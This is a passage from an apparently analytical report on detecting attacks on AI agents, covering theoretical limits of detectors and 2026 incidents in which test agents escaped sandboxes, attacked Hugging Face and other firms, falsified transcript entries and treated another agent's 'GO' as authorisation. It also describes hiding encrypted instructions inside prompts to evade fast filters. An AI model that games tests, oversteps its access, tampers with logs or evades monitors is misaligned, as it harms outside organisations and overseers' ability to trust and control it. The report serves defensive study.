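| Origin of the email | Genuine approvals | Invented approvals | Difference |
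|---|---|---|---|
| Known address, existing thread | 70% | 20% | 50 points |
| Known address, new thread | 20% | 30% | 10 points |
| Unfamiliar address | 10% | 50% | 40 points |

The distance is ½ × (0.5 + 0.1 + 0.4) = 0.5, so the two error rates must add up to at least 50%. A policy of paying only when the email is in an existing thread reaches this limit, because it allows 20% of the attacks and blocks 30% of the genuine requests.

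A company that can tolerate blocking only 1% of genuine requests catches far fewer attacks. Unfamiliar addresses are the strongest sign of an attack, but 10% of genuine requests also come from them, so the company could block only one in ten requests from such addresses and would catch 5% of the attacks. The same effect could explain why PIGuard catches almost nothing at a strict threshold despite respectable results at a loose one.

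Under this bound, a detector's detection rate minus its false-positive rate can't exceed the distance between the attacks and the harmless items. Horizon-Labs caught every planted attack on τ-bench at a 1% false-positive rate, so the distance in that test was at least 0.99. The distance can be smaller outside the test because the attacker chooses Q. In the refund example, an attacker who could send email from the same mix of addresses and threads as genuine colleagues would reduce it to zero.

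Imperfect detection can still prevent much of the harm. Suppose a detector catches half of all malicious tickets, its errors are independent, and the company blocks an attacker after the first alert. An attacker who needs five tickets to steal five customers' records would steal all five only about 3% of the time. If the company only dropped each flagged ticket, an attacker who needed one success and could try five times would succeed about 97% of the time. The errors probably aren't independent, because an attacker can reuse wording that worked.

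### Instructions and data in one representation

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, apply the total variation distance to the inside of a language model. A model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. The word "send" gets the same embedding whether it comes from the developer's instructions or a stranger's ticket. Their argument has three steps:

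1. If the model's internal states for trusted and untrusted text overlap, nothing that relies on those states can always tell where a text came from. When both kinds of text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is ½(1 − TV).
2. Untrusted text influences the states that determine whether the model calls a tool.
3. Training covers a limited number of texts, but an attacker can encode the same content in endless ways, such as by translating it or adding meaningless characters. Correct behavior on the training texts doesn't guarantee correct behavior on the others.

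They conclude that no mechanism inside such a model can guarantee "semantic-faithful control". A model with this property lets untrusted text affect its decisions about tools, refusals and memory only through the text's meaning, not through how that meaning is encoded.

The first step assumes that instructions and user input overlap in a model's later states. Individual tokens do overlap, and Pant and colleagues found that 62% to 82% of the tokens in a collection of system prompts also appeared in users' messages. But a model processes tokens in context, and its later states could keep track of each token's source. Pant and colleagues assume the later states overlap too, on the grounds that full separation would stop the model from processing instructions and user input in the same space. This doesn't follow, because a few of the numbers in each state could record the source while the rest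 carried the content. Pant and colleagues themselves cite ASIDE, a design that gives instructions and data different embeddings in one model.

Their measurements don't settle the question. They compared Llama 3.1 8B's internal states for 300 texts of each kind, using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy. It rose from 0.61 at the first layer they measured to 0.91 at the next, then fell to 0.76 by the last. They interpret this as substantial overlap, but two distributions that don't overlap can still have a small discrepancy if they are close together. They also averaged the states across each text, which discards information that might have separated the two kinds.

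The proof's conclusion is also stronger than its steps support. The steps show that finite training can't guarantee correct behavior on every encoding, but the conclusion is that the model must fail on at least one. A model that refused every tool call would be useless, but it would never fail in this sense, so failure isn't inevitable. The argument does support the weaker conclusion that training and testing alone can't certify a model as safe against every encoding.

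There is better evidence that real models have this weakness. Pant and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which adding nearly meaningless text made several models comply with requests they would otherwise have refused. But in their own test, two small models refused all five attacks, and only the wording of the refusals changed.

Semantic-faithful control wouldn't protect the support agent anyway, because a model that obeyed the bad ticket in every wording and language would have this property. Perfect knowledge of sources wouldn't solve the refund example either, because the agent would know that the email's sender made the claim but not whether it was true.

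The result covers an AI XDR detector that is itself a language model, because that detector reads the suspicious text alongside its own instructions. It excludes policy engines outside the model, so it doesn't apply to a gateway rule about customer numbers.

### Filters much faster than the model

Many detectors are far smaller than the models they protect, so they run quickly and cost little. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that for some models, an attacker can write prompts that produce harmful output but that no filter much faster than the model can distinguish from harmless prompts.

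The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which a person can create quickly but nobody else can solve without a long computation. The attack works as follows:

1. The attacker creates a puzzle and encrypts a harmful instruction with its solution. The puzzle and the encrypted instruction together look like random data.
2. A program that writes harmless prompts normally picks each word partly at random. The attacker uses the random-looking data to make those choices, so the prompt reads like any other.
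3. The model works backward from the words to the data, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and follows it.

A filter that doesn't have time to solve the puzzle can't tell that there is one. Ball and colleagues' puzzle starts with a number *r* and squares it *t* times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by *n*, the product of two secret primes. The solution is

r^(2^t) mod n

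For example, let *n* = 7 × 11 = 77, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10. The exponent is 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Someone who knows the primes can divide the exponent by 6 × 10 = 60, use the remainder of 4 in its place, and get 2⁴ = 16 almost at once. Everyone else has to square ten times. Real puzzles use enormous primes and far more squarings.

The theorem's main limitation is that Ball and colleagues designed the model for the proof, and they call its behavior contrived. An ordinary support agent doesn't search a ticket for hidden puzzles. The theorem shows that no fast filter can protect every possible model, but it gives no error rate for filters on existing models. The detectors in earlier tests failed for simpler reasons, such as unfamiliar formatting.

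A related theorem covers filters that check a model's output, even those that run for longer than the model. It also uses a specially constructed case, in which the harm is hidden. Ball and colleagues note that output filtering is easy when harm is easy to recognize. For the support agent, a monitor can compare the customer numbers in a query with the ticket writer's number without solving any puzzle.

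### The cryptographic assumption after 2026

The main theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. Ball and colleagues' version also assumes that there is no shortcut for repeated squaring without knowing the prime factors of *n*. A fast factoring method would provide that shortcut, and it would also break RSA, a widely used encryption system that relies on numbers of the same kind.

AI models found several weaknesses in other cryptography in 2026. On 30 November, Anthropic published an attack on some encryption based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. According to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), the results don't affect RSA. OpenAI and Anthropic then issued a joint statement disclosing weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, without naming the affected systems.

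Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the US National Security Agency's advice that these weaknesses affect 256-bit elliptic curves, another common basis for encryption. The agency still accepts RSA as a stopgap, which would be strange if it knew of a practical way to break RSA. But IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Ignore This'* (2026) reports that the head of the internet company Cloudflare, which had received a briefing, advised treating systems that use RSA as potentially vulnerable too. As of early December 2026, there is no public evidence against the assumption, but it is less certain than it was a year earlier.

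A large quantum computer would break the RSA-based puzzle. Ball and colleagues mention a newer kind based on a version of learning with errors, a lattice problem that researchers expect to resist quantum computers. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), explains that Anthropic's attack works only on certain lattices with extra algebraic structure, and that Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured ones. The basic form of learning with errors uses unstructured lattices, so puzzles based on it should be unaffected. CIRG also mentions recent non-quantum attacks that use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about the difficulty of certain logic problems, but these also target structured lattices.

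Ball and colleagues also prove versions of this result that don't need time-lock puzzles. If the model and the attacker share a secret key, a weaker assumption is enough, and even a much slower filter fails. But if a company's agent shares a secret key with an attacker, that is a more serious security problem than the filter's failure.

### Records that can settle a claim

Of the three results, the identical-information theorem matters most for AI XDR, because it doesn't depend on an unusual model or on cryptography. A product can get around this limit only by adding a record that distinguishes the two cases. The record must bear on the fact in doubt, and the attacker must be unable to falsify it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest proving the sender's identity cryptographically, asking the user, and checking claims against outside records.

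| Record | Can an attacker falsify it? | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Text of an email, ticket or web page | Yes | What the writer claimed |
| Earlier message quoted in an email | Yes | Nothing until someone finds the original |
| Note in the agent's memory | Yes, if the agent saves outsiders' claims | What the agent stored |
| Tool description or safety label | Yes, if the attacker runs the tool server | What the server's owner claimed |
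| User's request, logged by the harness | Not through a ticket or email | What the user asked for |
| Tool call and its arguments, logged by a gateway | Not without access to the gateway | Which records the agent requested and where it sent them |
| Kernel record | Not without control of the machine | What a program did |
| Customer's login or a signed email | Only with a stolen account or key | Which account sent the message |
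| Entry in the approval system | Only with access to that system | Whether the department head approved |

An attacker can influence a tool call without falsifying the record of it. The bad ticket may lead the agent to ask for five customers' data, but the gateway still logs the five numbers correctly. A kernel record is also hard to fake, as Sysdig argues, but it can't show whether a department head approved a refund.

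Quoted messages deserve particular suspicion because forged ones worked well in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's tests. Emails they developed against Claude Sonnet 4.6 also worked, unchanged, in 63.3% of cases on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro. A monitor with access to the user's sent mail could search it for the original of a quoted message.

For the support agent, the customer's login identifies who wrote the ticket, and the database shows whose records the agent requested. Together, these distinguish the bad ticket from the accountant's, so the theorem doesn't apply to that pair. But a product that monitors only the agent may lack this information unless the company connects it to the login system and customer database. If a customer's account were stolen, the company would need another check, such as phoning the number it already has on file.

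Human review counts as verification only if the reviewer can get information the detector doesn't have. A reviewer who sees only the refund email faces the same limit as the detector, but one who phones the department head can find out whether the approval is real.

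## Incidents and experience in deployed systems

Records can help settle a doubtful case only if someone reads them in time. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents they were testing had broken into other organizations' systems. Both companies had detailed records of the agents' actions, but OpenAI took 11 days to notice that its agents had reached the internet and begun attacking outside systems, and Anthropic took about three months to discover its earliest incident.

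These incidents were agent errors rather than criminal attacks, because no one directed the agents to cause harm. Researchers also stage attacks, as Uber did when it recreated Agent Flayer, but a demonstration can't show how often such attacks happen or get caught. Unless someone documented an alert at the time, any judgment that a product would have caught an incident is hindsight.

### OpenAI's test agents and Hugging Face

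In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure how well an AI can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and agents stuck on such tasks looked for other ways to pass.

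The agents turned an internal service for software packages into a message board and then used it to reach the internet. There they found login credentials belonging to users of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets, and used them to begin attacking the company. They eventually ran commands on 41 of its production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Schneier (2026) reports in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed related to the tests.

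In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

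OpenAI had several warnings:

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What its staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access | The sighting didn't lead to a wider response |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged agents probing the internal network | On-call staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that the run didn't have to stop |
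| 5 July | An alert followed the collapse of the package service under the agents' traffic | Staff took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it; testing resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity by internal accounts | Staff began stopping the tests and investigating |

The June alert came two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. It was correct, and the staff identified the test responsible. A more sensitive detector would not have helped, because the mistake was in how they chose to respond. The responders in June had also noticed the message board, but the leaders handling the July incident didn't know about it.

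The alert on 19 July was about an attack on OpenAI's own network. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents eventually gained administrator-level access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure. By then the attack on Hugging Face had been over for six days, and Hugging Face had announced it publicly. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials found in its investigation and learned that Hugging Face had already done so in response to its own breach.

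### How Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the clearest documented detection in this case. The company uses a language model to sort through its security records for unusual activity, and a combination of signals revealed the intrusion. This in-house system was not an AI XDR product and had no access to the agents' prompts or reasoning. It detected the agents by their effects on Hugging Face's machines, as it might have detected a human intruder.

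According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the agents entered production on Saturday 11 July, and Hugging Face cut off their access on Monday 13 July. The disclosure doesn't give the time of the first alert. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend delayed its response.

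Investigators later recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions. According to Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, these came from the agents' logs on a code sandbox, so the count doesn't show how much Hugging Face's own sensors recorded. Most of the actions failed, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). A human intruder who failed thousands of times in a few days would be conspicuous, so anomaly detection may have an advantage against agents that make so many failed attempts.

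Hugging Face used language models to analyze a log full of attack commands, which took hours instead of days. It first tried Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work because of those commands, and then switched to an open-weight model that it ran on its own machines. An AI XDR product that relies on an outside company's model to investigate alerts could run into the same refusals during an attack.

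### What other monitoring might have caught

OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of many of its models, but not in these tests. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) states that the company's current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because some agents wrote openly that they were attacking a third party without permission. But OpenAI made this claim in hindsight, about a system it has expanded since the incident, and the June alert had also reached people who could have stopped the test.

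OpenAI also ran its "auto-review" model, which checks risky tool calls before they run, on records from the incident. In preliminary tests, the model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. OpenAI doesn't give a false-positive rate for these tests, so they don't show whether the company could have kept the model on during ordinary research.

The security vendor Elastic matched each stage of the attack to detection rules that it already sold. This shows that the rules cover the right kinds of behavior, but not that they would have fired on this attack or that an analyst would have noticed the resulting alerts among all the others.

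OpenAI had a policy rule against internet access in these tests, but the agents got around it. A second, independent check on outgoing traffic might have raised an alarm when that rule failed, and OpenAI has since added more layers of this kind.

One exchange resembles an instruction-level attack, although no outsider was involved. An agent hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorization. A detector that read only the message would have found almost nothing suspicious. In hindsight, AIRGuard's test of authority suits this case better, because a message from another agent can't grant permission to attack a company.

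Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified some entries in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, so that the transcript showed one command when the agent had run another. The changes were small. OpenAI says that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read, which is hard to reconcile with the 7% figure unless the two investigations counted different things. Either way, the finding supports Sysdig's argument for comparing an agent's log with a kernel record.

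### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six runs, which affected three organizations, Anthropic's model Claude had broken into real systems. In each test, Anthropic had instructed Claude to break into a fictional target and told it that it had no internet access. Claude did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that provided the test environment, so the incidents involved human error as well as agent error.

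In four of the runs, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's web domain. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Each time, it identified the system as real but continued the attack.

In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Within about an hour, 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials stolen from it to get further into that company's systems.

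In the last run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The earliest of these three incidents happened in April, and Anthropic found all of them on 23 and 24 July. Anthropic has reached two of the affected organizations, and neither had noticed anything. The only documented automatic response was by PyPI, whose security systems removed the malicious package after it had run on 15 systems. PyPI's security systems had a piece of code to examine, as an antivirus program would.

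Anthropic had the transcripts throughout, and it acknowledges that monitoring the test logs in real time, or reviewing them more thoroughly, would have helped it find the problem sooner. It would probably have been enough to have a simple rule that raised an alert whenever a test that was supposed to have no internet access connected to a public address.

The other methods look weaker. A detector for injected instructions would have found nothing, because nobody had injected any. Comparing Claude's actions with its task wouldn't have helped much either, since the task was to break into a computer. Scanning 9,000 targets might have stood out, but scanning is normal in this kind of test.

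According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked this behavior. This is another claim made in hindsight, and it provides little evidence about products that customers would have to buy from other vendors.

*What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, notes that the company whose agent caused the harm may hold the only useful record and may not look at it unless someone outside the company asks it to. Even the best AI XDR product for their own agents would not have given the affected organizations a record of Claude's reasoning.

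### Attacks from outside

In a 2025 criminal attack through an agent's tools, an unofficial Postmark server secretly copied users' email. A gateway between the agent and the server would have logged only an ordinary call to send a message. A company that reviewed each new version before installing it had the best chance of avoiding the attack, because the malicious behavior was in the server's code.

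Datadog, a company that sells monitoring software, detected a different kind of attack much faster. sysdesign-wiki's *When an AI agent came knocking* (2026), a third-party summary of a Datadog post, describes an attack, closest to a criminal one, in which an AI agent submitted a malicious change to one of the company's open-source projects. Datadog uses language models to screen about 10,000 proposed code changes a week, and its system raised an alert "a few seconds" after this one arrived.

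However, Datadog's system was checking code from an outsider's agent, not monitoring one of the company's own agents for signs of manipulation. One quick alert also doesn't show how many false alerts the system raised.

Help Net Security reports that Sysdig's researchers found a ransomware campaign, JADEPUFFER, in which the attacker's AI agent diagnosed and fixed a failed login in 31 seconds. A person would hardly have had time to open an alert about the failed login.

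None of these attacks resembles the bad support ticket, so they provide no evidence about how often a product catches that kind of attack in real use.

### Time to detection and containment

The times below aren't strictly comparable, because some run to the first alert and others to the end of the harmful activity.

| Case | Kind | Who or what noticed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious code change at Datadog | Criminal attack | Datadog's screening system | A few seconds from submission to alert |
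| Claude's package on PyPI | Agent error | PyPI's security systems | About an hour from publication to removal |
| Intrusion at Hugging Face | Agent error | Hugging Face's monitoring system | About two and a half days from entry to loss of access |
| The same agents at OpenAI | Agent error | OpenAI's security tool | 11 days from renewed internet access to the alert that led to containment |
| Anthropic's earliest incident | Agent error | Anthropic's review of old transcripts | About three months |

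In the two fastest cases, a scanner had malicious code to examine. Detection took longer when someone had to notice a pattern of activity. McDaniel (2026), in *AI Agent Threat Response*, argues that an agent with valid credentials can look normal until its actions form a dangerous sequence, and by then it may already have used the credentials. McDaniel works for GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding exposed credentials and so benefits from this argument. The argument does fit the attack on Hugging Face, which began with real users' credentials.

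Responders also have work to do after an alert. On 20 July, within hours of starting its investigation, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that they had used for messages. It reported that it had shut down all work with the affected family of models by 23 July, then found another version still running and stopped it on 29 July. A product advertised as able to stop an agent in seconds may still leave behind accounts, files and copies of the model.

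OpenAI's new rules set a target for its monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to show that the alert is false, or they must pause the activity. This is an important change, because the test in June continued when nobody saw a need to stop it. An hour could still pass before the activity is paused. The agents at Hugging Face needed almost 13 hours to get from one machine to administrator access across several clusters, so a pause after an hour could have prevented most of the damage there, but it would be far too late to stop the support agent's email.

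### How many alerts are real

Few organizations publish the outcomes of their alerts. Uber's figures are the most useful, and they show that only about a third of the reviewed alerts were true positives. Incident reports from OpenAI and Anthropic describe particular alerts and discoveries but don't give the total number of alerts or the share that staff confirmed.

Anthropic's review does offer something that most incident reports lack, a count of the runs in which nothing of this kind turned up. Six harmful runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Suppose a monitor had caught all six and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest:

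false alarms = 141,000 × 0.01 = 1,410

Only about one alert in 236 would have been real. For half the alerts to be real, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.004%. Reaching that rate would be especially difficult here, because the harmless runs also consisted of attempts to break into computers.

Harmful behavior was much more common in OpenAI's tests than in Anthropic's. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 that attacked Hugging Face were at most a few percent of them. Many of these agents had impossible tasks and could recruit one another through the message board. A detector with the same error rates would have produced far more useful alerts in OpenAI's tests. An ordinary company can't assume that either rate applies to its agents, which mostly do office work with normal safeguards.

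### Surveys and measurements by vendors

Sysdig's product announcement cites an IBM survey in which 77% of organizations said their adoption of AI was outpacing their ability to govern it. This figure doesn't show how many organizations keep the records that an investigation needs. The announcement doesn't give the sample size or describe the respondents. IBM sells AI governance software and Sysdig sells monitoring, so both companies benefit from a high figure.

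The question was also too broad to show how many companies log their agents' activity. A company might record every tool call or none, however confident it feels about governance. A useful survey would have separate questions about whether the company logs prompts, tool calls, tool results and changes to memory, how long it keeps the records, and whether anyone reads them. Anthropic kept full transcripts, so it could have truthfully reported logging its agents' activity even during the months when it hadn't noticed the incidents.

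Direct measurements can mislead too. McDaniel cites GitGuardian's research on the Shai-Hulud credential theft campaign as showing how many secrets are on an average developer's laptop. The research found more than ten credentials on 44% of the machines, but a chart in the same article describes these machines as compromised, so they may not be typical. Attackers may have reached them because their owners were careless with credentials.

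### What incident reports leave out

Somebody noticed every incident described here, so these cases can't show what share of attacks a monitor catches. The attacks that nobody noticed probably differ from these, because an attack that crashes a service or triggers 17,000 actions is easier to find than one that sends a single email to the wrong address.

Discovery can also depend on chance. Hugging Face noticed an intrusion and announced it, which helped OpenAI connect its agents to the breach. OpenAI's announcement then led Anthropic to search its old transcripts. Within two days, Anthropic's count of such incidents rose from zero to three, although its agents had done nothing new. A rise in reported incidents may therefore reflect more searching, more agents or more dangerous agents, and it's impossible to tell which from the count alone.

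METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. These incidents are good evidence that the problem isn't limited to one company. But calculating a rate would require knowing how many agent runs people examined and how carefully.

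Companies also influence what the public learns. OpenAI set the dates that Wijk and colleagues could investigate and could remove non-public information from their report. It gave them more than a thousand transcripts, and they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where their report says so. They also acknowledge that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Vendors of AI XDR products have even more freedom, because they can publicize an attack that their product caught and not mention the ones that customers found by other means.
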